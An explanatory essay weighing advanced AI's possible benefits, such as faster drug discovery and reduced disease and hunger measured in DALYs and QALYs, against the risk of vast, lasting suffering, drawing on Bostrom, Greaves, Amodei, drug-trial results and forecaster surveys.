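# Advanced AI and Welfare Beyond Extinction: Weighing the End of Disease and Hunger Against the Risk of Extreme, Lasting Suffering

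## The outcomes being compared and the terms needed

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is a stronger notion, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including medical research. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, and people who expect one disagree sharply about how it would affect the lives of those who live to see it.

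*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Chronic illnesses such as heart disease, stroke and diabetes account for nearly two-thirds of all death and ill health, according to a release from the medical journal *The Lancet* on the news site Scimex. Roughly 645 million people, 7.8 per cent of the world's population, went hungry in 2025, according to the estimate in UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* (2026). An AI that did decades of biological research in a few years might prevent tens of millions of deaths annually. The same AI, if badly built or misused, might also produce a worse-than-death outcome, meaning a future that those living in it would have reason to prefer not to live through.

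### Why "will it kill everyone?" does not settle the matter

Much of the debate about advanced AI is about death. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want a global ban. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone will still die within a few decades from ordinary causes. He thinks building it is more like having risky surgery for severe heart disease than playing Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk of death but, if it works, gives the patient many more years in better health. The patient can fairly ask whether the operation could kill them, but a "yes" is not a reason to refuse until they know what they would lose by refusing.

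The answer "no" would not be a reason to go ahead either, because survival is good only if the life that follows is tolerable. The surgical comparison is too favorable here, because in Bostrom's simplest model a launch either succeeds or kills everyone at once. He also openly sets aside several topics he calls "arcane", including digital minds with moral status, and much of the worry about extreme suffering is about such minds. Suppose the surgeon added that one patient in a thousand wakes in permanent agony with no means of ending it. Many people who would accept a one-in-ten risk of death might now hesitate.

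### Four kinds of outcome on one grid

Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they would affect and how badly. *Existential Risks* (2002) has a grid of six boxes, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) has a larger one. The larger grid's vertical axis is scope, the size of the population at risk, which runs from personal through local and global (everyone alive) to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). The horizontal axis is severity, which can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing, where "crushing" means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Probability would be a third axis.

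His examples in the personal row are the loss of one hair, a stolen car and a fatal car crash. The crushing column runs from the fatal crash at the bottom up through genocide, a short-lived global tyranny and ageing to an X in the top corner, which marks existential risk. Ageing's place directly below the X is surprising, since hardly anyone thinks of it as a risk, presumably because it happens to everybody.

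The grid has no axis for good outcomes, so the simplest way to place a large benefit on it is as the removal of existing harms. An AI that ended most disease and hunger would remove many of the harms in the crushing column. For larger benefits, Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses the "existential eucatastrophe", the positive counterpart of an existential catastrophe. The term, which she takes from Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, means an event that adds about as much expected value as humanity's whole future already has, or more. She lists "friendly" advanced AI as a candidate. Curing disease alone would be an immense good for everyone alive, but it might not qualify because it need not change much about the next billion years.

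Lasting extreme suffering lies off the opposite edge of Bostrom's map. He added two bracketed labels to his axes, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity, and explained in a note that on some theories of value there are states much worse than death, but he did not discuss the subject further. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for an effective altruism conference, used the same map to introduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering far beyond everything Earth has seen so far. He extended the severity axis on the grounds that being tortured for the rest of one's life, with no chance of escape, is arguably worse than dying in a car crash.

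| Kind of outcome | Scope | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit | Global or trans-generational | Removes existing crushing harms | An end to most disease and hunger |
| Ordinary harm | Personal to trans-generational | Imperceptible to crushing | A recession in one country; a fatal crash |
| Extinction | Pan-generational | Crushing | The premature end of intelligent life from Earth |
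| Lasting extreme suffering | Pan-generational or cosmic | Hellish | Vast numbers of beings in lives worse than death |

"Ordinary" harms are those that leave humanity able to recover, however terrible they are for the victims. The word is uncomfortable because the category includes genocide. Tail outcomes are those at either end of the range, extremely good or extremely bad, and most people think they are improbable.

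### What "existential risk" includes

Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. This technical meaning is wider than the everyday one, a risk that everyone dies. He divides existential risks into four classes, and only the first, human extinction, requires that humanity end early. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", which is close to the greatest feasible control over nature. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that irreparably wastes most of the value it could have achieved. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

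Bostrom's example of a flawed realisation is a rich, capable civilisation of machines that has replaced biological life but has no conscious experience. In Greaves's more political example, humanity survives, but advanced technology lets an oppressive regime take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in wretched conditions. She also notes that some thinkers doubt that extinction would be so bad, either because they doubt that people who never exist lose anything or because they give far more weight to suffering than to happiness. She expects that even these thinkers would call permanent tyranny a catastrophe.

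The term "existential catastrophe" is broad enough to cover both a galaxy of unconscious machines and a galaxy of tormented minds. An estimate of existential risk alone therefore doesn't show how much of the risk is of an empty future and how much is of extreme suffering, a difference that could reverse a decision. Bostrom allows that one existential catastrophe might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Daniel also points out that some s-risks are not existential risks. If a universe were one-quarter full of suffering and three-quarters full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could say that humanity had fulfilled its potential. On that view, the universe would be an s-risk but not an existential risk.

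A judgement about value is therefore part of the definition. Bostrom acknowledges that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on a view of what a good future is. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, objects that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral assumptions, which can distort which risks people study and what policies they recommend. That is a fair warning, but it does not offer a way to rank a tyranny against an extinction without some moral view.

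### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a day's parking costs $6, the fine for not paying is $50, and inspectors catch one in ten drivers who don't pay. The expected cost of not paying is 0.1 × $50 + 0.9 × $0 = $5, which is $1 less than the price of parking.

The expected fine of $5 a day is an average, and no driver pays that amount on any particular day. The figure is useful because over 200 working days the fines will probably total about $1,000, while buying tickets would cost $1,200. The arrival of superintelligence, if it happens, will not be repeated in this way. Expected value is still the standard way to combine chances and stakes in a one-off gamble, but nobody can justify using it there by appealing to long-run averages.

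Greaves uses expected value to define existential catastrophe more precisely. A world dictatorship might be almost sure to last until humanity dies out, with a 1 per cent chance that someone overthrows it. If humanity's "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because the good future remains possible. Greaves rejects that conclusion, and expected value gives a better one. If the future is worth 100 units before the takeover, 0 if the regime lasts and 100 if it falls, its expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. The takeover has removed 99 per cent of the expected value, which is more than the 50 or 90 per cent that Greaves suggests as possible thresholds for an existential catastrophe.

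Her benchmark is a painless and immediate extinction, which scores 0 on this scale, but a bad future can score below 0. If life under the regime is so bad that the lasting dictatorship scores −200, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × (−200) + 0.01 × 100 = −197. The fall from 100 is then 297 units, nearly three times the loss from extinction. The −200 is invented, and much of the difficulty lies in finding a principled number to replace it.

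In expected-value calculations, a larger number of victims can also make up for a shorter duration. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them without relief, with everything back to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value equals that of extinction, although it is not permanent. She calls the case unrealistic and sees reason to include permanence in the definition, to keep attention on the dangers people actually worry about.

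### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, to combine length and quality of life in a single measure. NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund, defines one QALY as a year of life in perfect health. Two years at 50 per cent of full health also equal one QALY, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. A drug that gives a patient ten more years at 70 per cent of full health adds seven QALYs.

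The scale goes below zero for states of health valued as worse than death. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, researchers interviewed 1,200 adults in 2023 about states described in a standard health questionnaire. Each person valued ten states by "time trade-off", which measures roughly how much length of life someone would give up to be well. Full health scores 1 and death 0. The worst state scored −0.567, so ten years in it count as −5.67 QALYs, and offsetting them would take nearly six years of full health.

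Public health calculations already include the idea of a life worse than death, so it is not an invention of futurists. The figure of −0.567 comes from interviews in which members of the public imagined severe illness. It is no evidence that the worst suffering a mind could undergo is only a little over half as bad as a healthy year is good.

### Whose welfare counts

A comparison in QALYs must also specify whose QALYs count. On a person-affecting view, a choice matters for how it affects people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a narrow form of this view that counts only people alive now. On an impersonal view, the welfare of possible future beings also counts, even if the choice determines whether they ever exist.

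The philosopher Derek Parfit separated the two by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion, and the second would kill about 83 million more. If only existing people count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to extinction. Parfit thought the second step "very much greater", because extinction also rules out everyone who would have descended from the survivors. Bostrom's most cautious figure for those descendants is 10¹⁶ lives, based on a billion people living on Earth at a time for another billion years. That is more than a million times the number killed in the 99 per cent war.

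The same disagreement arises over whether to delay advanced AI. The Alignment Forum's page *Existential risk* quotes Bostrom's impersonal calculation that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But with a delay of even a century, nearly everyone alive today would die without the cures. Bostrom has now analyzed the question from both perspectives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be one component of a more plausible view.

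On the strict person-affecting view, beings whose existence depends on our choice do not count, even minds that someone creates in order to torment them. Few people can accept that, and many who are drawn to the view hold that we have no duty to create happy lives but a strong duty not to create miserable ones.

Tail outcomes are a problem for expected value calculations because the stakes can grow without limit. In expectation, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is worse than the certain death of everyone now alive. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the result depends on a guess, or on two guesses when both enormous gains and enormous torments are possible, as in a two-sided Pascal's wager.

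## What curing disease and ending hunger would be worth

The benefits are easier to measure than the risks. People already suffer the harms that better medicine and cheaper food would remove, and epidemiologists and UN agencies count those harms every year. It is harder to estimate how much of any improvement would be due to AI, because medicine was improving before AI and would keep improving without it.

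### The yearly burden of disease

Roughly 60 million people died in 2023, including 4.67 million children under five. A count of deaths leaves out people who live for decades with blindness, back pain or depression, so epidemiologists also use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. They multiply the years a person spends ill by a weight for severity, then add the years lost by dying early. Someone who lives for ten years with an illness of weight 0.2 and then dies 30 years early loses 0.2 × 10 + 30 = 32 DALYs. Preventing one DALY does about as much good as adding one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), although researchers set the weights for the two measures differently.

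The main source for such figures is the Global Burden of Disease study. Its paper *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in 2023, or about four months of health for every person alive. Non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and depression caused 1.80 billion of them. Infections, together with maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions, caused 681 million, and injuries caused the rest. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, caused 193 million, more than stroke (157 million) or diabetes (90 million).

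Much of this burden is already shrinking without advanced AI. After adjustment for population growth and ageing, the rate of DALYs fell by 12.6 per cent between 2010 and 2023. The rate for diarrhoeal diseases roughly halved, and the rates for HIV/AIDS and tuberculosis fell by more than 40 per cent. The raw total still rose by 6 per cent, because there are more people and they are older. The rates for anxiety disorders and depressive disorders also rose, by 63 per cent and 26 per cent.

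Nearly half of all DALYs (1.27 billion) come from 88 risk factors that people can change, such as smoking and air pollution. High blood pressure alone accounts for 8.4 per cent of all DALYs, about 235 million, even though cheap pills for it have existed for decades. It is not obvious that these patients lack new knowledge, but it could still help them if it led to, say, a yearly injection in place of a daily pill that people forget to take.

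The age at which people die also varies widely. A companion paper from the same research network, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), gives an average age at death of 80.9 for women in high-income countries and 35.6 for men in sub-Saharan Africa. The African figure is low partly because the population is so young, so it is not a life expectancy. Even so, most of the people who die there die too young to benefit from a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and many die of things that rich countries already prevent or treat.

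DALYs can reasonably measure what medicine could achieve, but not a future of extreme suffering. Their severity weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, so no illness can count as worse than death. Yet the British adults who valued health states for the EQ-5D value set rated some of them much worse than death.

### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known case for very large gains is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" exists. He uses that term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would do a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and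 directing the people or robots who carry them out.

He argues from the history of biology, where a few tools and techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines, have driven much of the progress. He guesses that about one such discovery arrives each year, that together they account for more than half of all progress, and that better researchers could make them at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many also came years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Successful work often began as a small side project, so money was not the main limit. And because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a large AI workforce could pursue many at once.

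CRISPR is a less convincing example than it looks. Biologists noticed the repeating sequences in bacteria in 1987, but no experiment showed that they form part of an immune system until 2007. Researchers had to know that the immune system existed before they could repurpose it, so a good part of those 25 years went on laboratory work. A cleverer researcher might have run the right experiment sooner, which supports some speed-up, but it is hard to derive a tenfold one from this example.

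Amodei discusses at length what would hold AI back. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and studies on people can take years or decades. Biological data are often too noisy to isolate the effect a researcher cares about. Living systems are so interconnected that changing one part has unpredictable effects on others. Laws, regulators and people's habits slow progress further. Because of these limits, he predicts a tenfold speed-up and is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one.

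In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply from the science publisher Asimov Press, McCarty describes limits that are hard to overcome. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells, a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. One laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling its reactions, and more intelligence would not have helped much unless somebody had looked in the dish. McCarty also doubts that biologists have good enough data for a superintelligence to use its full ability. He still expects AI to speed up biology, but he thinks faster experiments and better measurements have to come first.

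If the compression happened, Amodei would expect nearly all natural infectious disease to end, cancer to fall by 95 per cent or more, Alzheimer's to be preventable, most mental illness to be curable and the human lifespan to reach about 150 years. He admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list. He also has an obvious interest in these predictions because he heads a company that sells AI, and he partly concedes this by remarking that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits.

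### From an idea to a treated patient

A new drug starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think drives the disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that acts on the target, and they test the molecule in cells and animals. Three phases of human trials follow, then a regulator's decision, and then the slow work of getting the drug to the people who need it. AI has changed some of these steps far more than others.

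| Step | What happens | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Researchers pick a protein or process that may drive the disease | AI has proposed targets, but few have reached large trials |
| Designing a molecule | Chemists look for something that acts on the target | Large: about 18 months at one company, against the usual 4 to 6 years |
| Phase I | A small group takes the drug to check its safety | Success in 75 to 90 per cent of cases, against roughly half |
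| Phase II | Patients take the drug to see whether it works | No clear difference |
| Phase III | A large trial confirms or refutes the benefit | Too few results to judge |
| Approval and delivery | Regulators review the drug and health systems supply it | Little evidence of a difference |

General-purpose models can now do some of the design work. In one test, Anthropic gave its Claude models a written guide to designing binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. The models ran open-source protein-design software, made every design decision without human input, and produced 30 designs for each of 16 targets. Two independent laboratories then made the proteins and measured whether they bound. The measurements were interpretable for 15 targets, and the models had produced binders for 14 of those.

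AI can plan experiments too. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 run an automated laboratory, only 2 of the 480 plates of experiments the model designed had basic flaws.

A protein that binds its target in a dish may still fail as a medicine because it damages the liver, never reaches the right tissue, or binds a target that has little to do with the disease. Santoro (2026), writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, thinks AI has barely touched the last of these problems. Designing a molecule is mostly chemistry and physics, which have firm rules and plenty of data for a model to learn from. Choosing the right target requires knowing what causes the disease, and biologists understand only some of those causes. Bringing one drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, and most of that is spent on clinical trials and the drugs that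 fail in them, rather than on designing molecules.

Rentosertib is the most interesting test so far, because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills people two to four years after diagnosis. In a 12-week Phase IIa trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. Patients on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres. AJMC reported wide 95 per cent confidence intervals, from 10.9 to 185.9 for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. The trial is encouraging, but the intervals overlap and the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that led patients to stop treatment.

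Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of its Phase III programme in July and planned to enrol the first patient in September. The trial will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company hopes to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030. Enrolment would take 26 of the 48 months between the first patient and approval, with each of the roughly 50 hospitals and clinics recruiting about one patient every four months.

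Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take nearly 11 years even if nothing went wrong, compared with the usual 10 to 15. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's chief executive, told reporters that AI gets Insilico to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics partly support him. Let *d* be a drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary. A trial needs about 16 ÷ *d*² patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is 256 per group when *d* is 0.25 and 64 when *d* is 0.5, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients. At Insilico's pace, recruiting a quarter of the patients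 would take six or seven months instead of 26.

The patients would still have to take the drug for 52 weeks, though, and regulators would want enough patients in the trial to detect rare side effects. Covid vaccines won approval in nine months, partly because infections were common enough for trials to show quickly whether the vaccines worked. A trial of a drug against ageing might take decades, because researchers would have to follow participants as they aged.

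AI could shorten trials indirectly, by finding drugs with much larger effects, but the results so far do not show that it has. Santoro summarises a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules in trials. They passed Phase I 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with a historical norm of about half, but their Phase II success rate was an ordinary 40 per cent or so. BCG estimated that the chance of getting from the first trial to the market had risen from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. Nearly all of that increase comes from Phase I, where going from 50 to 85 per cent multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.7. BCG assumed an ordinary success rate in Phase III because it had no record to go on.

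The data firm PitchBook also found 40 per cent success in Phase II, but compared it with an industry average of 29 per cent, which makes the same number look like an improvement. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* adds that the companies had completed only 10 trials. Four successes in ten trials would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent.

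Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that the research institute of IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, counted only drug programmes whose use of AI it could verify. It found that 75 per cent of them succeeded in Phase I, and that their Phase II success rate was no different from that of comparable companies. The Phase II result is mildly good news, because it suggests that AI isn't just getting weak drugs through the early stage to fail later. But across the industry, developing a drug took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade, partly because companies struggled to enrol patients.

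The Japanese company Takeda said in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill developed with AI, had succeeded in two Phase III trials. More than half of the patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to World Pharma Today. In July 2026 Takeda was still preparing its application to the US regulator, AJMC reported. Zasocitinib is good evidence that AI can help make a better molecule, but weaker evidence that AI can find new causes of disease, because the protein it blocks, TYK2, was already the target of a psoriasis drug on the market. If rentosertib succeeds, it will be stronger evidence that AI can find new causes.

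### What forecasters expect

Drug trials show what current AI can do, but Amodei's forecast is about much stronger systems. The most detailed forecasts for those systems come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of LEAP's tenth survey wave, from June and July 2026. The panel answered many of the questions twice, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes AI in the slow scenario as a capable assistant, and in the rapid one as matching or beating the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

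Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Deaths would fall by 850,000 even in the slow scenario, so faster AI progress accounts for 1.15 million of the 2 million fall in the rapid scenario, or a little over half.

Even the difference between the scenarios may overstate AI's effect, because a forecaster who imagines rapid AI progress may also imagine a richer or better-governed world. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Others thought AI might reduce the poverty itself.

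The experts are far more cautious than Amodei about ageing. US life expectancy is now 79. They expect it to reach 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress, a difference of ten years. Amodei thinks a lifespan of 150 could come within about a decade of powerful AI. Delivery probably explains some of the gap, since a treatment that exists in 2040 does not raise life expectancy until people get it. But the gap is too large for delivery to explain all of it, and most of these experts evidently don't expect a compressed century even if AI outperforms the best human scientists.

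The Gallup World Poll asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.44 in 2025. Surprisingly, most groups of forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect it to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. Some mentioned that wealth would not spread widely and that there would be a "crisis in human purpose". Others pointed out that the average hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic.

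The average life rating barely changed during a pandemic that killed millions of people and was surely bad for welfare. That should make one suspicious of the measure as well as of the benefits. The average also doesn't account for how many people are alive, so saving a million people who would rate their lives at the average of 5.44 would not change it.

### Hunger, income and politics

The UN's estimate of 645 million hungry people has a wide margin of error. A speaker at the UN briefing on the 2026 report gave a range of 608 to 696 million. The 645 million estimate is nearly 14 million lower than the figure for 2024 and 43 million lower than that for 2022, according to UN News. The previous year's edition put the 2024 figure at 673 million, according to ISAAA's *UN SOFI* (2026), but the new numbers imply about 659 million. The agencies therefore lowered their 2024 estimate by about 14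 million, as much as the fall they now report since that year. Three falls in a row are better evidence of a real decline than one, and the Food Security Portal's *SOFI 2026* (2026) reports that the head of the UN's food agency took them as proof that hunger is not inevitable.

Hunger is the extreme end of a wider lack of adequate food. About 2.7 billion people could not afford a healthy diet, according to the World Hunger Education Service's *2026 State of Food Insecurity & Nutrition in the World* (2026). IISD (2026) reports that moderate or severe food insecurity, which includes skipping meals or settling for worse food, affected 25.8 per cent of the world's population in 2025 and 56.6 per cent of Africa's. Africa has 309 million hungry people, more than Asia for the first time.

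The most commonly cited causes of hunger are war, poverty, bad weather and high food prices. ISAAA blames conflict and food inflation for the rise in hunger across Africa and Western Asia in 2024. In 2025 hunger worsened in parts of Africa and in some countries at war, even as the world average improved. None of these causes looks much like a shortage of scientific knowledge. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen made the classic argument that people starve when they have no means of getting food, which can happen even when food is plentiful. Better seeds do little for a family in a besieged town, and a farmer who can't afford seed gains little from a better rain forecast.

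Recent aid cuts are an example. The charity Action Against Hunger has had to reduce its staff by more than 60 per cent and scale back more than 40 per cent of its nutrition sites, according to Nutrition Insight's *SOFI 2026* (2026). Its staff still know how to treat malnourished children.

Technology can reduce hunger by changing incomes and prices. Better fertilisers, pesticides and machines raised harvests across the twentieth century and saved millions of people from hunger, and Amodei thinks AI could bring about a second Green Revolution. If food prices fall by 20 per cent, a poor family that spends 60 per cent of its income on food has 12 per cent of its income free for more food or anything else. But a family that lives by selling crops could lose from the same fall in prices, unless its harvest grew enough to make up for it.

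Growth matters more over the long run, and forecasts of it differ widely. Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology, but he stresses that this would not happen by default. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expects developing economies to grow by about 6 per cent in 2050 even with rapid AI progress, compared with 4.4 per cent in 2025. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. If it grew by 20 per cent a year, it would reach about $12,400 in ten years, compared with about $3,600 at 6 per cent and about $3,100 at 4.4 per cent.

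Some of those forecasters also worried that AI would harm poor countries. Such countries have often grown rich by moving workers from farms into factories, and robots might bring the factories back to rich countries. Rich countries do better in the same forecasts, with growth of 5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent over the past two decades.

The claim that hunger is about income and politics seems right for wars and sieges. For ordinary poverty it is true but incomplete, because technology can raise incomes. Since 2022 the number of hungry people has fallen by about 14 million a year. At that pace it would take 45 years to reach zero, and by a rough calculation there would be about 14.5 billion person-years of hunger in that time (645 million × 45 ÷ 2). If AI doubled the pace, hunger would end in half the time, with about 7 billion fewer person-years of hunger. Nobody has shown that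 AI would double the pace, and assuming a steady decline is optimistic because wars keep making hunger worse.

### What a one-year head start is worth

The same reasoning applies to a cure. Take a treatment that removes half of the burden of ischaemic heart disease in the people who get it, and suppose it eventually reaches 80 per cent of them. Without AI it would arrive in 2045, and with AI it arrives in 2044. The gain is the yearly burden, times the share that the treatment removes, times the share of patients it reaches, times the number of years that AI saves:

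193 million × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 77 million healthy years.

The treatment prevents 77 million DALYs a year once it is in full use, or 2.3 billion over 30 years. AI accounts for only one of those years of benefit, because the other 29 would have come anyway. Crediting AI with all 30 would overstate its contribution thirtyfold.

A slow roll-out makes little difference to the gain. Suppose the treatment reaches 20 per cent of patients in its first year, then 40, 60 and finally 80 per cent. If AI moves this whole schedule forward by a year, coverage is 20 percentage points higher in each year from 2044 to 2047 and unchanged after that. Each of those four years adds 19.3 million healthy years, for the same total of 77 million. The gain shrinks if AI moves only the invention forward, because an earlier drug does not help patients who are waiting for clinics and nurses that arrive no sooner than before.

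The calculation also assumes that the drug works. If it is only about to enter human trials and has a 15 per cent chance of reaching the market, which is within BCG's range for AI-discovered drugs, the expected gain falls to about 12 million healthy years. DALYs also overstate the benefit of a single cure, because they measure each early death against the life expectancy of the healthiest populations, while a man who survives a heart attack at 70 may get cancer at 75.

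Speeding up all of medicine would bring a much larger gain, but its size depends heavily on which steps AI speeds up. The estimates here assume that 50 years of ordinary progress would remove half of today's disease burden, in equal steps. If AI fitted those 50 years into five, as in the faster version of Amodei's forecast, advances would arrive 22.5 years early on average. The gain would be 0.5 × 2.80 billion × 22.5 = 31.5 billion healthy years, or nearly four for each person now alive. If AI only shortened the design stage, from four to six years down to 18 months, each advance would arrive about 3.5 years early, and the gain would be 4.9 billion healthy years, or about seven months per person. Evidence from drug trials up to late 2026 fits the smaller figure better, but those trials tested drugs from AI much weaker than the kind Amodei has in mind.

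Neither figure includes longer lifespans, because DALYs don't count years beyond a normal life expectancy. Those extra years could outweigh all the other benefits, and they largely determine the results of Bostrom's life-expectancy model of when to launch superintelligence. If all 8.3 billion people alive today gained another 75 healthy years, they would gain about 620 billion years in total. That is still only about one healthy year for every 16,000 future lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate.

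## What eternal suffering would mean and how AI could cause it

Researchers can use hospital and death records to estimate how many healthy years an earlier cure would save, but no such records exist for the worst outcomes. People often call these outcomes "eternal suffering", a phrase that combines things that can vary separately: how many beings suffer, how intensely, for how long, and whether they can escape or die.

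### Number, intensity, duration and escape

One person tormented for ten billion years would suffer for ten billion person-years. Everyone alive today together lives through 8.3 billion person-years each year. A torment that anyone would call eternal can therefore involve less total suffering than two years of equally intense torment for the whole world. Many people would still find the one person's torment much worse because it all falls on someone who never gets a rest, which the total doesn't reflect.

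The duration of suffering should be measured by the time the victim experiences. If a digital mind ran 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, it would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year.

Intensity is harder to quantify. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were imagining these conditions, and people who have them might judge differently. But some severely ill people do choose euthanasia where it is legal. Sotala and Gloor also raise the possibility of mental states worse than any that present biology can produce. A human in extreme pain may faint or go into shock, and a designed mind need not have those limits, though nobody knows whether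 these worse states are possible.

Death has so far ended everyone's suffering and removed every torturer. Advanced technology might change both. Sotala and Gloor describe futures in which captors keep their victims alive indefinitely or heal them to hurt them again. The owner of a digital mind could also restore it from a copy. If someone is free to leave a life but stays, that is at least some evidence that the life is bearable. If they cannot leave, that evidence is gone, and death no longer limits how much one person can suffer.

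### Could it literally never end?

If consciousness depends on physical processes such as computation, a mind needs energy to think or feel, so endless suffering would seem to need an endless supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that, barring exotic gravitational effects, a civilisation can recover only a finite amount of energy in total, whatever the shape of the universe or the history of its expansion. This is because matter and radiation spread out as space expands, and a machine that pulls matter in by gravity has a limited reach however large it grows.

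A civilisation could try to get round this by using less and less energy. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* recounts the physicist Freeman Dyson's proposal that life could hibernate for longer and longer periods, and so do infinitely many calculations with a finite store of energy. Krauss and Starkman reply that a working mind has to get rid of heat, which sets a minimum temperature and therefore a minimum power consumption while it is awake. The hibernating mind would also need an alarm clock, which uses power and eventually fails. Computers that give off almost no heat would help, but a mind with a finite memory must eventually erase old contents to make room for new ones, and erasing uses energy.

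The argument about memory is weaker for suffering than for life in general. A civilisation wants new thoughts, but a mind that relived the same hour of agony over and over would still be suffering, and it might not need to erase anything. Krauss and Starkman hold that consciousness inherently involves observing things and discarding memories, which is plausible but unproven.

A finite supply of energy can still sustain suffering for a very long time. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a machine could turn the Sun's entire mass into usable energy, it could power one mind that uses that much for about 3 × 10³⁸ years, or a billion such minds at once for about 3 × 10²⁹ years.

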